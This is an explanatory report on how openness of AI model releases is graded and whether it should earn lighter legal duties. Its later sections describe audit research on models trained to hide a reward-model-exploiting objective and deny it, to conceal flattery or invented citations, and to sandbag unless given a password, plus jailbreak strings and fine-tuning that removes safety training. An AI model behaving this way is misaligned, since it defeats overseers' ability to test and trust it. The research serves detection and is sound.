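# Which kinds of AI model openness should earn lighter safety and transparency duties

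## What a model release contains and what an exemption lifts

An open AI model is one whose developer publishes some or all of its parts, so that other people can run, study and change it. Developers of closed models don't publish these parts and instead sell access through an app or a programming interface. Some lawmakers treat the two differently. The European Union's AI Act places fewer duties on certain open releases than on closed ones, and an American exemption dates from August 2026. One argument for such rules is that a developer who has opened a model to inspection has already done part of what the law would require. Whether that is true depends on what the developer published, because the word "open" is used for very different releases.

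The term "open source" comes from software. Programmers write source code that other programmers can read, and an open-source licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. A language model also needs code, but most of its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a computer has adjusted while processing a very large collection of text. Nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, ask whether the dataset or the model itself should count as the "source", but they don't settle the question. Their framework came out of a meeting of more than 40 researchers and practitioners convened by Mozilla and Columbia University.

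The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has since written one for AI. The AI definition keeps the four freedoms to use, study, modify and share. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that it does not require a developer to release the full training data, only "sufficiently detailed information" about it. They also describe the complaint of open-washing, in which a company calls its model open while withholding what others would need to examine or reproduce it.

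### The parts of a release

Basdevant and colleagues sort the parts of a model into datasets, code and weights. The sorting varies a little from one body to the next (the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* lists weights under data), but a developer deciding what to publish has roughly nine things to decide about:

- The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it.
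- The architecture is the design that fixes how the weights combine into a calculation, such as the number of layers and what each layer does.
- Inference code loads the weights and runs the model.
- Training code prepares the data and adjusts the weights.
- Training data is the material the model learned from: a very large general collection for the first stage, called pretraining, then smaller sets of worked examples and of comparisons that mark one answer as better than another.
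- Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights that the developer saved at intervals during training.
- Evaluation results are the scores and findings from tests of the model, sometimes with the test questions and the code for running them.
- Documentation is the written description of the rest, typically a model card for the model, a datasheet for the data and a technical report.
- The licence sets the terms on which others may use, change and pass on what they download.

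Basdevant and colleagues treat documentation and licences, unlike the other items, as attributes that attach to each part of a release separately. A developer can put a permissive licence on the weights and publish nothing else, and people will still describe the whole release by that licence.

Safeguards are a third attribute in their framework, and they argue that these belong to the whole product more than to the model inside it. A chatbot company can screen what users type, filter what the model writes back and keep logs. Someone who downloads the weights gets the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but not the screening, filtering or logging. OpenAI warns in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that some users of its open models will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its products.

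### From closed to fully open

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, arranges the options for releasing a model on a scale of seven levels. The table shortens the levels and uses Olmo 3.1, from the research institute Ai2, as the example of a fully open model.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
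|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing: they have no contact with the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model inside one app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| Access through a programming interface (API) | Send the model requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also adapt the model by training it further | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
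| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code with restrictions | Also study how the developer made the model, within the licence's limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | All of the above, with no limits on use | Olmo 3.1 (Ai2) |

People usually call the models in the top four rows closed. The biggest step is to the fifth row, because from there on the developer no longer controls who runs the model or how they modify it.

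The scale is a good first orientation but too coarse for deciding who should be exempt from which duties. It includes licence terms only once data and code are released, so a model with downloadable weights and almost no licence conditions sits on the same row as one with many. It leaves out documentation, so a developer who publishes weights with a hundred pages of test results ranks level with one who publishes weights and a paragraph. Several research groups have built scores with finer steps, but a total score has a similar drawback, because a legal duty usually concerns one particular component, such as the training data, and the total doesn't show whether the release includes it. Basdevant and colleagues say that work remains to identify the minimum set of components outsiders would need to reproduce a model, and the minimum set they would need to repeat its evaluation.

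### Four releases

Four models show how much releases differ.

Olmo 3.1 32B Think is a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, or weights. The non-profit Ai2 released it in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use without payment or permission. Ai2 also released the datasets, code and checkpoints from every stage of training, which its *Olmo 3* announcement calls the entire model flow. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry confirms that the pretraining data is public and documented.

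OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. Its weights are also under Apache 2.0, and its model card covers its architecture and the results of OpenAI's safety tests. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches two open AI reasoning models* reported that OpenAI declined to release the training data. In the card, OpenAI describes the data only as trillions of tokens (fragments of words) with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

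Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under its own licence. Users must accept the licence and provide personal information before they can download the weights. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry records that Meta provides code for running the model but not for training it, publishes no datasheet, and describes the pretraining data in two sentences, which mention public posts on Instagram and Facebook.

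The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists a technical report and parts of the company's infrastructure code alongside the weights. Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models when it came out. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) ranks it second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style knowledge work.

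Olmo 3.1 is the unusual case among the four. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that more open-weight models were becoming available but that far fewer developers released their data and methods. It named the gpt-oss family as a prominent example of open weights with minimal other disclosure. Moonshot had not disclosed K3's training datasets when it announced the model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, which appeared before the technical report. Ai2 has meanwhile gone further toward full disclosure. On 30 November 2026 it released five small models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. The release includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them saved every 1,000 training steps, so that researchers can see when in training an ability appears, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. These models are far smaller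 than K3, and the most complete releases so far have not been the most capable.

Documentation also varies, even between releases that would both count as having a model card. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss-120b has long chapters on dangerous capabilities. Moonshot AI's card for *Kimi K3* reports dozens of benchmark scores in coding, office work and vision, alongside those of closed rivals, but has no section on safety testing.

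Licences also vary. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to any multimodal model in the family (one that handles images as well as text, for instance) from people living in the European Union and companies based there, so an auditor in Brussels would have no licence to run such a model on their own machines. Moonshot's terms are narrower. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause that requires businesses selling access to hosted models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Willison also gives the company credit for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source". Revenue and user limits affect large competitors. They leave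 a university laboratory free to study the model, but they don't stop a criminal, who has no reason to respect a licence.

### Duties, and what it means to lift one

Laws on AI models contain two broad kinds of duty. A transparency duty requires the developer to record or disclose facts about the model, for example by publishing a summary of its training data. A safety duty requires the developer to deal with serious risks by testing for them, reducing them, securing the model or reporting incidents. For example, a developer might have to find out before release whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b. It retrained copies of the model as an attacker might, measured what they could do, and concluded that even these copies stayed below the level it classes as high risk.

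An obligation to run a test is a safety duty, and an obligation to publish its result is a transparency duty. A developer may have either duty without the other.

A data summary published six months late is still useful to the people who wanted it, but a safety test that late is worth much less if the weights are already public, because the developer can't recall them. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for casual users, but a determined person can get a copy from anyone who saved one.

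An exemption frees some developers from a duty that the law places on everyone who offers a certain class of model. The law describes the type of release that qualifies, based on the licence, which parts are public, how capable the model is, or several of these at once. Any duty that the exemption does not mention stays in force, so a law can excuse an open developer from the data summary and still require the weapons test. Open models could also face heavier duties. Bengio and colleagues mention stricter testing before release as one idea for open-weight models, alongside exemptions from regulatory reporting.

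Lawmakers can have two different reasons for lifting a duty. The first is that they want more open models. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues note, and published weights let poorer institutions build on that work, for instance by adapting a model to a language that large companies neglect. A legislature could decide that this is worth some loss of information or safety, which is a value judgment that facts about checkpoints or datasheets can't disprove. The second is that they believe the release already achieves the duty's purpose, so the paperwork would add nothing. This is a factual claim, and it can be true of only some parts of a release.

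Testing an exemption means asking, for each part of a release, whether that part lets outsiders check what the duty should reveal or prevent, and whether releasing it adds a risk that the duty should contain.

When the duty is to test a model for help with biological weapons, open weights let outsiders check the developer's work, but too late to inform the decision to release the weights. For example, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single high-end graphics processor, so a university group can download it and repeat OpenAI's test, or design a harder one, without asking permission. But an attacker can get the same file at least as early and train the refusals out of the model. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that it can neither add protections nor revoke access after release, so the university group's findings can't do what a test before release is meant to do, which is to help decide whether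 to keep the weights private.

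## How studies grade the openness of a release

The seven-level scale gives a whole release a single position. A finer method grades each part of the release separately, then adds up the grades. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) used this method on 46 systems, 40 that generate text and six that generate images. The two researchers were writing while the European Union finished the AI Act, and they feared that lighter rules for "open source" models would reward companies for using the term too loosely.

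### Fourteen dimensions

Their framework has 14 dimensions in three groups:

- Availability covers the training code, the data and weights of the base model, and the data and weights of the finished model. A base model is what comes out of pretraining, before the developer tunes it to follow instructions.
- Documentation covers the description of the code, the description of the architecture and training setup, a preprint (a paper that has not gone through peer review), a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet.
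- Access covers an installable software package, an API and the licence.

Short written criteria determine whether a system is graded open, partial or closed on each dimension. For example, base-model data is open if outsiders can inspect all of it, partial if they can inspect some, and closed if they can inspect none. If a system has several licences, the most restrictive one determines the grade.

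Anyone can propose a grade but must provide evidence, usually a link to the developer's documentation, a preprint or source code. A domain expert reviews each proposal before publication. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse used no third-party information, so a developer gets no credit for facts that outsiders uncovered. They published every grade with its evidence and criticise the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard of developers, for not letting others challenge its individual data points.

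They demonstrate the method on two models whose makers called them open source, BigScience's BloomZ and Meta's Llama 2. BigScience published the code for training, tuning and running BloomZ and documented its data in detail. Meta published only scripts for running Llama 2 and described the pretraining data as a new mix from publicly available sources. It also did not release the more than one million human comparisons between answers that it used to tune the model. Both sets of weights were available, Llama's after the user filled in a consent form, so someone who checked only for weights would have found the two releases similar.

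### What the survey found

Developers shared weights far more readily than data. According to Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, almost half of the text generators would count as open if judged by weights alone, but only a handful would if judged by instruction-tuning data. They name datasets as the area that lags furthest behind. Peer-reviewed papers had almost disappeared, and companies were publishing blog posts and preprints instead.

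Three systems from research groups, BloomZ, AmberChat and an early OLMo, came close to full openness. Roughly the bottom third of the ranked systems offered little beyond their weights. Systems from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral were in the lower ranks. *How Open Are Open Models?*, a summary of the study, reports that neither Llama 2 nor Llama 3 earned a single "open" grade.

The data grades are the least certain part of the survey. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say they examined the data only superficially, because developers combine and edit datasets in ways that are hard to retrace. They report that even the developers of the most open systems described their data more than they shared it.

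The study's evidence for open-washing is the gap between what companies announced and what they published. Meta introduced Llama 2 as the next generation of its "open source large language model" but released almost nothing except restricted weights. This gap is well documented, but the motive behind it is harder to establish. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that companies withhold training data to escape scientific and legal scrutiny, but a "closed" grade shows only that the data is missing. A company might also withhold data to keep a commercial advantage, or because it has no right to share it.

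### The index since 2025

The survey has become a standing database, the European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched in February of that year. According to the index, a small team of academics and volunteers maintains it. The team includes any instruction-tuned system whose maker describes it as open, and grades the largest model in the latest version of each family, according to a copy of the grading rules in Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*.

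The grading rules have changed since the 2024 study. Base-model weights used to count as fully open only if the training procedure was also open, but now open weights are enough. The study accepted licences that forbid harmful uses, whereas the index accepts only licences approved by the Open Source Initiative. The website's filters now cover 12 dimensions and omit the software package and the API. A model's grade can therefore change even if its developer does nothing, which would be awkward if a legal duty depended on the grade.

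The team still grades the data for the base model and the finished model separately. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026) explains that developers often publish the fine-tuning data but keep the pretraining data private.

On 27 August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index had 123 entries, apparently ranked by openness. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in Beijing, came first, followed by the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, BloomZ and OLMo. OpenAI's gpt-oss was 61st, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was 82nd and Llama 4 was 86th. Kimi K3 had no entry a month after its release. The exact ranks mean less than they seem to, because long runs of entries, including one of 12 models, are in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests ties.

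Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, is in that run, at 96th. Its weights are licensed under Apache 2.0, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information on its pretraining or fine-tuning data. On the day of the release, Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of open-washing for equating "open-weight" with "open-source". Mistral had recently signed a letter championing open data, and Liesenfeld cited Apertus as proof that a European developer could do better. Liesenfeld also wrote that true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible without documented data, which goes too far, because anyone can test Mistral's weights on new questions. It is much harder to find out whether the model saw an old test's questions during training.

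Lumo, an AI assistant from the privacy company Proton, ranked last. In an update to its criticism, the European Open Source AI Index reports Proton's objection that Lumo is a product that runs on open models, not a model itself. The index's team replied in effect that Proton's privacy page still called Lumo's code open source. Both points seem fair, and a regulator would also have to decide whether to grade the product or the model inside it.

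As of May 2025, most new models landed near the middle of the openness scale, often because they were built on Llama or Mistral models that were not very open to begin with (European Open Source AI Index, 2025). A company that fine-tunes Llama can publish everything about its own fine-tuning, but it can't publish Meta's pretraining data.

### Points, classes and a pass mark

Other groups have combined the same kinds of evidence differently. In Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, a release can earn up to 6 points for the availability of the model, which covers its weights and licence, and up to 12 for transparency about the data and methods used to make it. Ai2 (2025) reports that its Olmo 3 32B Think, the version before Olmo 3.1, ranked first.

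Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* gives 3 points for open weights, while closed weights behind an API can earn 2. A developer who publishes weights but forbids commercial use gets no points for the licence, so giving up control over the model earns only one more point, out of 18, than API access can. This scoring may suit a customer who only wants to use the model, but it would mislead a regulator who worries about misuse. Artificial Analysis says the index measures the degree of openness and does not presume an optimal score.

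MusGO, an index for music generators that builds on the Radboud framework, gives its essential categories more weight than its desirable ones. In its assessment of 16 music models, training data was the most closed category.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework (2024) sorts releases into three classes according to which components the developer provides under open licences. The lowest class, "open model", requires the architecture, final weights, evaluation results, a technical report, a model card and a data card. "Open tooling" adds the code for training, testing and running the model. "Open science" adds the training data, the code that processed it, a research paper and the intermediate checkpoints. The framework gives no total score, so a developer can't make up for a missing component with a good grade elsewhere. On a strict reading, gpt-oss-120b doesn't qualify even for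 the lowest class, because OpenAI published no data card.

The Open Source Initiative's AI definition is simpler still, because a release either meets it or doesn't. It requires information about the training data, the complete code for building and running the system, and the settings and weights from training, according to OODA Loop's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition*. That article's headline overstates the data requirement. Llama did not meet the definition when the definition came out, according to heise online's *Open Source Initiative presents AI definition*.

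### Scoring the four releases

In the Radboud method, an open grade is worth 1, a partial grade ½ and a closed grade 0, and every dimension counts equally. The table applies the index's current criteria for its 12 dimensions to the four example releases. The grades for Olmo 3.1, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 are based on the index's evidence notes, so some may differ from its official colours. The Kimi K3 grades are based on its public pages and the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) entry, which covers an earlier Moonshot model.

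| Dimension | Olmo 3.1 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finished-model data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base-model weights | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Finished-model weights | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Training code | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Code documentation | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Architecture and training setup | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Preprint | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Peer-reviewed paper | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
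| Model card | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Datasheet | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Licence | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 12** | **11½** | **4½** | **3** | **5** |

In the European Open Source AI Index, Olmo 3.1 loses half a point because the peer-reviewed paper cited for it predates the model. gpt-oss-120b gets a partial grade for its licence because Apache 2.0 covers only the weights, according to the index's *GPT OSS* entry. Llama 4 gets half marks for weights because Meta puts conditions on the download.

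Grading Kimi K3 took more guesswork. It gets half a point for training code because, according to The Decoder, the infrastructure code that Moonshot AI released includes fast routines for the model's attention layers. Moonshot's technical report covers the training stages and infrastructure. It also discusses the pretraining data but doesn't let anyone inspect it, so both data grades are 0. The licence gets 0 because of its revenue clause.

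Second place in the table depends on whether K3 gets credit for base-model weights. The index links to the same files for gpt-oss's base model and its finished model, so OpenAI gets credit twice for one set of weights. For Kimi K2.5, the index records that the team found no base-model weights. The table gives K3 the credit, as the index did for gpt-oss. If it followed the index's treatment of K2.5 instead, K3 would drop to 4 points and fall behind gpt-oss-120b.

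The order also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse weighted them equally for simplicity, but say that someone who needs to know what is in the training data might give those dimensions more weight. The next table compares equal weights with two alternatives. The first counts each of the three data dimensions (both kinds of training data and the datasheet) three times. The second gives availability, documentation and access a third of the score each, so the licence, now the only access dimension, counts as much as all the documentation dimensions combined.

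| Weighting | Olmo 3.1 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 dimensions equal | 96% | 38% | 25% | 42% |
| Data dimensions count triple | 97% | 25% | 17% | 28% |
| Three groups equal | 97% | 41% | 18% | 31% |

Olmo 3.1 ranks first and Llama 4 last under every weighting. Giving data more weight widens Olmo's lead but doesn't change the order, because the other three releases all score zero on data. When the groups are weighted equally, gpt-oss-120b overtakes Kimi K3 by about ten points, entirely because of its licence. Each of these weightings is defensible, but a law with a 40% threshold would exempt Kimi K3 under one and gpt-oss-120b under another, even if neither release changed.

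### A graded scale or a single pass mark

Supporters of a graded scale object that a pass mark discards most of the evidence. Of the four, only Olmo 3.1 would meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. The other three would get the same failing result, even though OpenAI's licence allows nearly any use and Meta's does not. A developer far below the pass mark also has little reason to publish slightly more, whereas on a graded scale each extra document counts toward the score.

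Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also object on political grounds that if openness depends on one criterion, such as the licence, companies will lobby over that criterion or satisfy it with the least informative part of the release. They compare this with fair-trade coffee, where large companies adopted the label and pressed for weaker standards for it. A company might gain a legal exemption by doing the same with "open source".

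The argument for a pass mark is that a developer either owes a legal duty or doesn't, and needs to know which before release. A score of 42% can't settle that without a cutoff, and adding one turns the scale back into a pass mark, based on disputable weights. Companies can also lobby over the weights. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expect them to argue for the dimensions that are easiest to satisfy, but accept that regulators may use scores to set a cutoff.

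Much of the disagreement disappears once the purpose of the grades is clear. A researcher choosing a model to study, or a journalist checking a company's claim, is better off with the full row of grades. A legal exemption needs a yes-or-no test, but the test can be limited to the components that the duty concerns. The Model Openness Framework's classes are closer to such a test than an average is, because each class is a checklist. But a regulator who cared only about training data would still have to check that component separately.

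### What a total leaves out

When a score is an average, one kind of disclosure can offset the absence of another. If Moonshot published all of K3's pretraining data, the model's score would rise from 5 to 6. A peer-reviewed paper covering all parts of the system would raise it by the same amount, but would not let anyone search the data for copyrighted books or leaked test questions.

Equal weighting can also penalize the same omission more than once. A developer who publishes no training code usually loses points for code documentation too, and one who withholds data can lose three points. Ai2 gets no points for releasing intermediate checkpoints.

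Nobody chose these dimensions for their value to safety testing, which is the larger gap for safety duties. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse mention safety evaluation when they introduce the documentation group, but none of the group's six criteria requires it. A model card needs to explain the architecture, training, fine-tuning and evaluation, and benchmark scores can serve as the evaluation. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss-120b has safety chapters but gets the same score of 1 as Meta's card for Llama 4. Moonshot could raise its score from ½ to 1 by describing K3's training more fully, without adding anything about safety tests.

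For image generators, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's 2024 survey replaced the two instruction-tuning dimensions with watermarking, which helps people recognise a synthetic image, and the screening of prompts. A developer could earn full marks for watermarking by documenting that its images carried no watermark. That is a sensible way to grade openness, but a safety duty would concern whether the images are watermarked.

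## What outsiders can test when they have the weights

Olmo 3.1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3 all get full marks for their weights in the openness table, but the grading rules don't cover what a tester can do with the files. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that a tester can do far more with a model's weights than through a chat window. At the time, the publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had relied on queries and limited documents such as model cards. The paper concluded that such audits miss too much, and that readers can't interpret an audit properly unless they know what access the auditors had.

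### Levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. This is enough to run a set of test questions, or to try to talk the model into something it should refuse. The main weakness is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so testing can prove that a fault exists but not that the model has none. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying fault.

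Some developers' APIs also return the probability that the model gave to each token it might have written next. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure". An auditor who sends the request 100 times has only about a 1% chance of seeing that reply, but could read its probability from a single query if the API returned it.

A developer can also offer fine-tuning, in which the auditor supplies examples and the developer trains a copy of the model on them using its own computers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, specify that this fine-tuning should be unfiltered. A filter that rejects harmful examples would block the ones a safety tester most needs.

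White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass between the model's layers) and the gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. An auditor can get nearly all of this without a copy of the weights if they can run any computation on the model while it stays on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access.

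| Test | Queries only | API with extras | Full access on the developer's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading token probabilities | No | If offered | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | If offered | Yes | Yes |
| Reading activations and gradients | No | In part, if offered | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping a copy to test again later | No | No | No | Yes |
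| Examining the training data | No | No | No | No |

### What the weights add

Someone who has downloaded a model can test it for as long as they like, while outside evaluators of closed models work to the developer's timetable. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week before its release, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week or two, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed for technical reasons. They also depend on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model, whereas people who have downloaded a model can keep testing it even if the developer stops offering it.

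Access to the weights is less useful to testers who can't run the model. One high-end graphics processor can run gpt-oss-120b, but Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so storing them in memory takes 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Few outside groups have that much hardware to spare for an audit. As a result, the fewest people can test the largest open-weight models, which most need scrutiny, though testers can rent the machines or use a company that hosts the model.

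A downloaded model also stays the same. A developer can update a hosted model overnight, so a tester who repeats last month's questions may get different answers just because the model changed. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists a base that "providers can't change or deprecate" among the benefits of open weights. A second group of auditors can therefore check the first group's result on the identical model. Charnock and colleagues also want stable access to closed models, partly because it would stop developers from reporting only their best runs.

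Casper and colleagues discuss looking inside the model at greater length than any other benefit of having the weights. They give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander, but the next one might be different. With the weights, the auditor can also train a simple classifier to guess from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't do better than chance, the activations probably don't encode that information, which would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics. But a better classifier might find a signal that the first one missed.

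Gradients can guide a program toward strings of text, often gibberish to a human reader, that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. These strings can also work on other models, so outsiders can use the weights of one model to help test another. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from searches of this kind on open models.

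Finally, a tester with the weights can measure what the model does after someone has adapted it. A model may refuse a task that it is able to do. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Attackers could do this to a closed model without a fine-tuning API if its weights leaked, but any competent attacker can do it to an open-weight model on the day of release. Testing an open-weight model with its refusals in place can therefore miss abilities that attackers could use.

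### The auditing experiment of March 2025

Casper and colleagues argued mostly from what each technique could do in principle. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) reports a practical test, in which researchers led by Anthropic gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams of people to find it.

The aim concerned reward models, which developers often use in training to score a language model's answers in place of human judges. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit those mistakes. The researchers invented 52 of them, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and trained the language model on synthetic documents that described them as fact. They then trained it to exploit most of the 52. The finished model also exploited the few they had held back, which suggests that it had learned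 a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

Four teams tried to find a hidden aim in a model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and didn't find it.

The successful teams used several routes between them:

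- They searched the training data, where the synthetic documents about reward models were waiting to be found.
- They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features that people can try to label, such as "text about flaws in reward models".
- They attacked the model through its behaviour. For example, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, describe the idea of making a model write the user's half of a conversation. Secrecy training mostly concerns what the assistant may say, so the model may give the secret away when it writes as the user.

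The experiment showed that people who don't know what to look for can find an aim that a developer has deliberately hidden. It is much weaker evidence that the weights made the difference, because the three successful teams had both the weights and the data, and the fourth had neither. One way to find the aim was to search the documents, which outsiders can't do if a developer releases only the weights. Of the four example releases, only Olmo 3.1 would give outsiders what those three teams had.

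Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail for some other reason, such as less experience, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with only the API. The game also used only one model, which did have something hidden for the teams to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the game included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure how often auditors raise a false alarm.

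### Later comparisons of audit tools

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 audits in total, and could make ten guesses at the end of each.

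With ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box. The best had the model continue raw text, without the usual chat format, from varied openings supplied by a second model, and it raised the rate to 58.0%. The next two had the model write the user's turn (53.2%) or continue an answer whose opening words were already written (51.6%).

White-box tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. Part of the problem was that the agent couldn't use what it found. In a model that cheated on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions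 about puzzles and code.

Cywiński and colleagues found a similar ranking in an earlier, smaller comparison, which tested tools on models that withheld a secret word, a hidden instruction or the user's gender. Black-box tools that dictated the first words of the model's answer worked best. Tools that read the model's internal state helped consistently, but less.

These results count against the simplest version of Casper and colleagues' argument, that seeing inside a model is what makes an audit rigorous, but they don't show that a commercial API is good enough. Cywiński and colleagues count as "black-box" some methods that go beyond standard API access, such as having the model complete a half-written user turn. An auditor with the weights can run the model in any format, while an auditor of a hosted model can use only the formats the developer offers. So even auditors who never look at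 activations may benefit from having the weights, because they can use the model in ways its developer never intended.

Black-box tools have also failed badly in harder conditions. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One team trained two models to perform below their true level unless the prompt contained a password, and three harmless models with odd habits that could look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to tell the two groups apart.

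The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and checking activations for signs of deception, and classified one model out of five correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. The activation check did pick out one sandbagger, but the harmless models' odd habits set off false alarms there too. In a second phase, the team could train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question brought the sandbaggers up to full performance. The team still classified only two of the five correctly, because training sometimes improved the harmless models as well. But training revealed what every sandbagger could do, which matters more in a test of dangerous capabilities than identifying which models are sandbagging. To train a model, a tester needs its weights or a developer willing to fine-tune it on request.

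Auditors who can only read a model's outputs may do worst when those outputs don't include the model's reasons. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in a set of models. The agent's success with black-box tools rose with the share of biased answers in which the model openly used the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

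All of this evidence comes from planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that these may be easier to find than behaviours that arise by accident across a whole training run. Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, say that their sandbagging models, which were trained directly to hide, may be harder to catch than a model that has to reason its way to the same strategy. Both teams built their main test models on Meta's Llama 3.3, and Cywiński's team used Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 2. Without published weights, researchers outside the big companies could hardly have developed or compared these tools.

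### How government testers used open weights

Governments also test open-weight models, mainly to learn what the models can do. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work.

The British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together and published their findings on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it planned to release the weights. They tested only K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and ran only some of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

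The ExploitBench test has 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. K3 scored 32%. The previous strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%. The most serious outcome is for the model to run code of its own choosing on the target. K3 didn't manage this on any of the tasks, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20.

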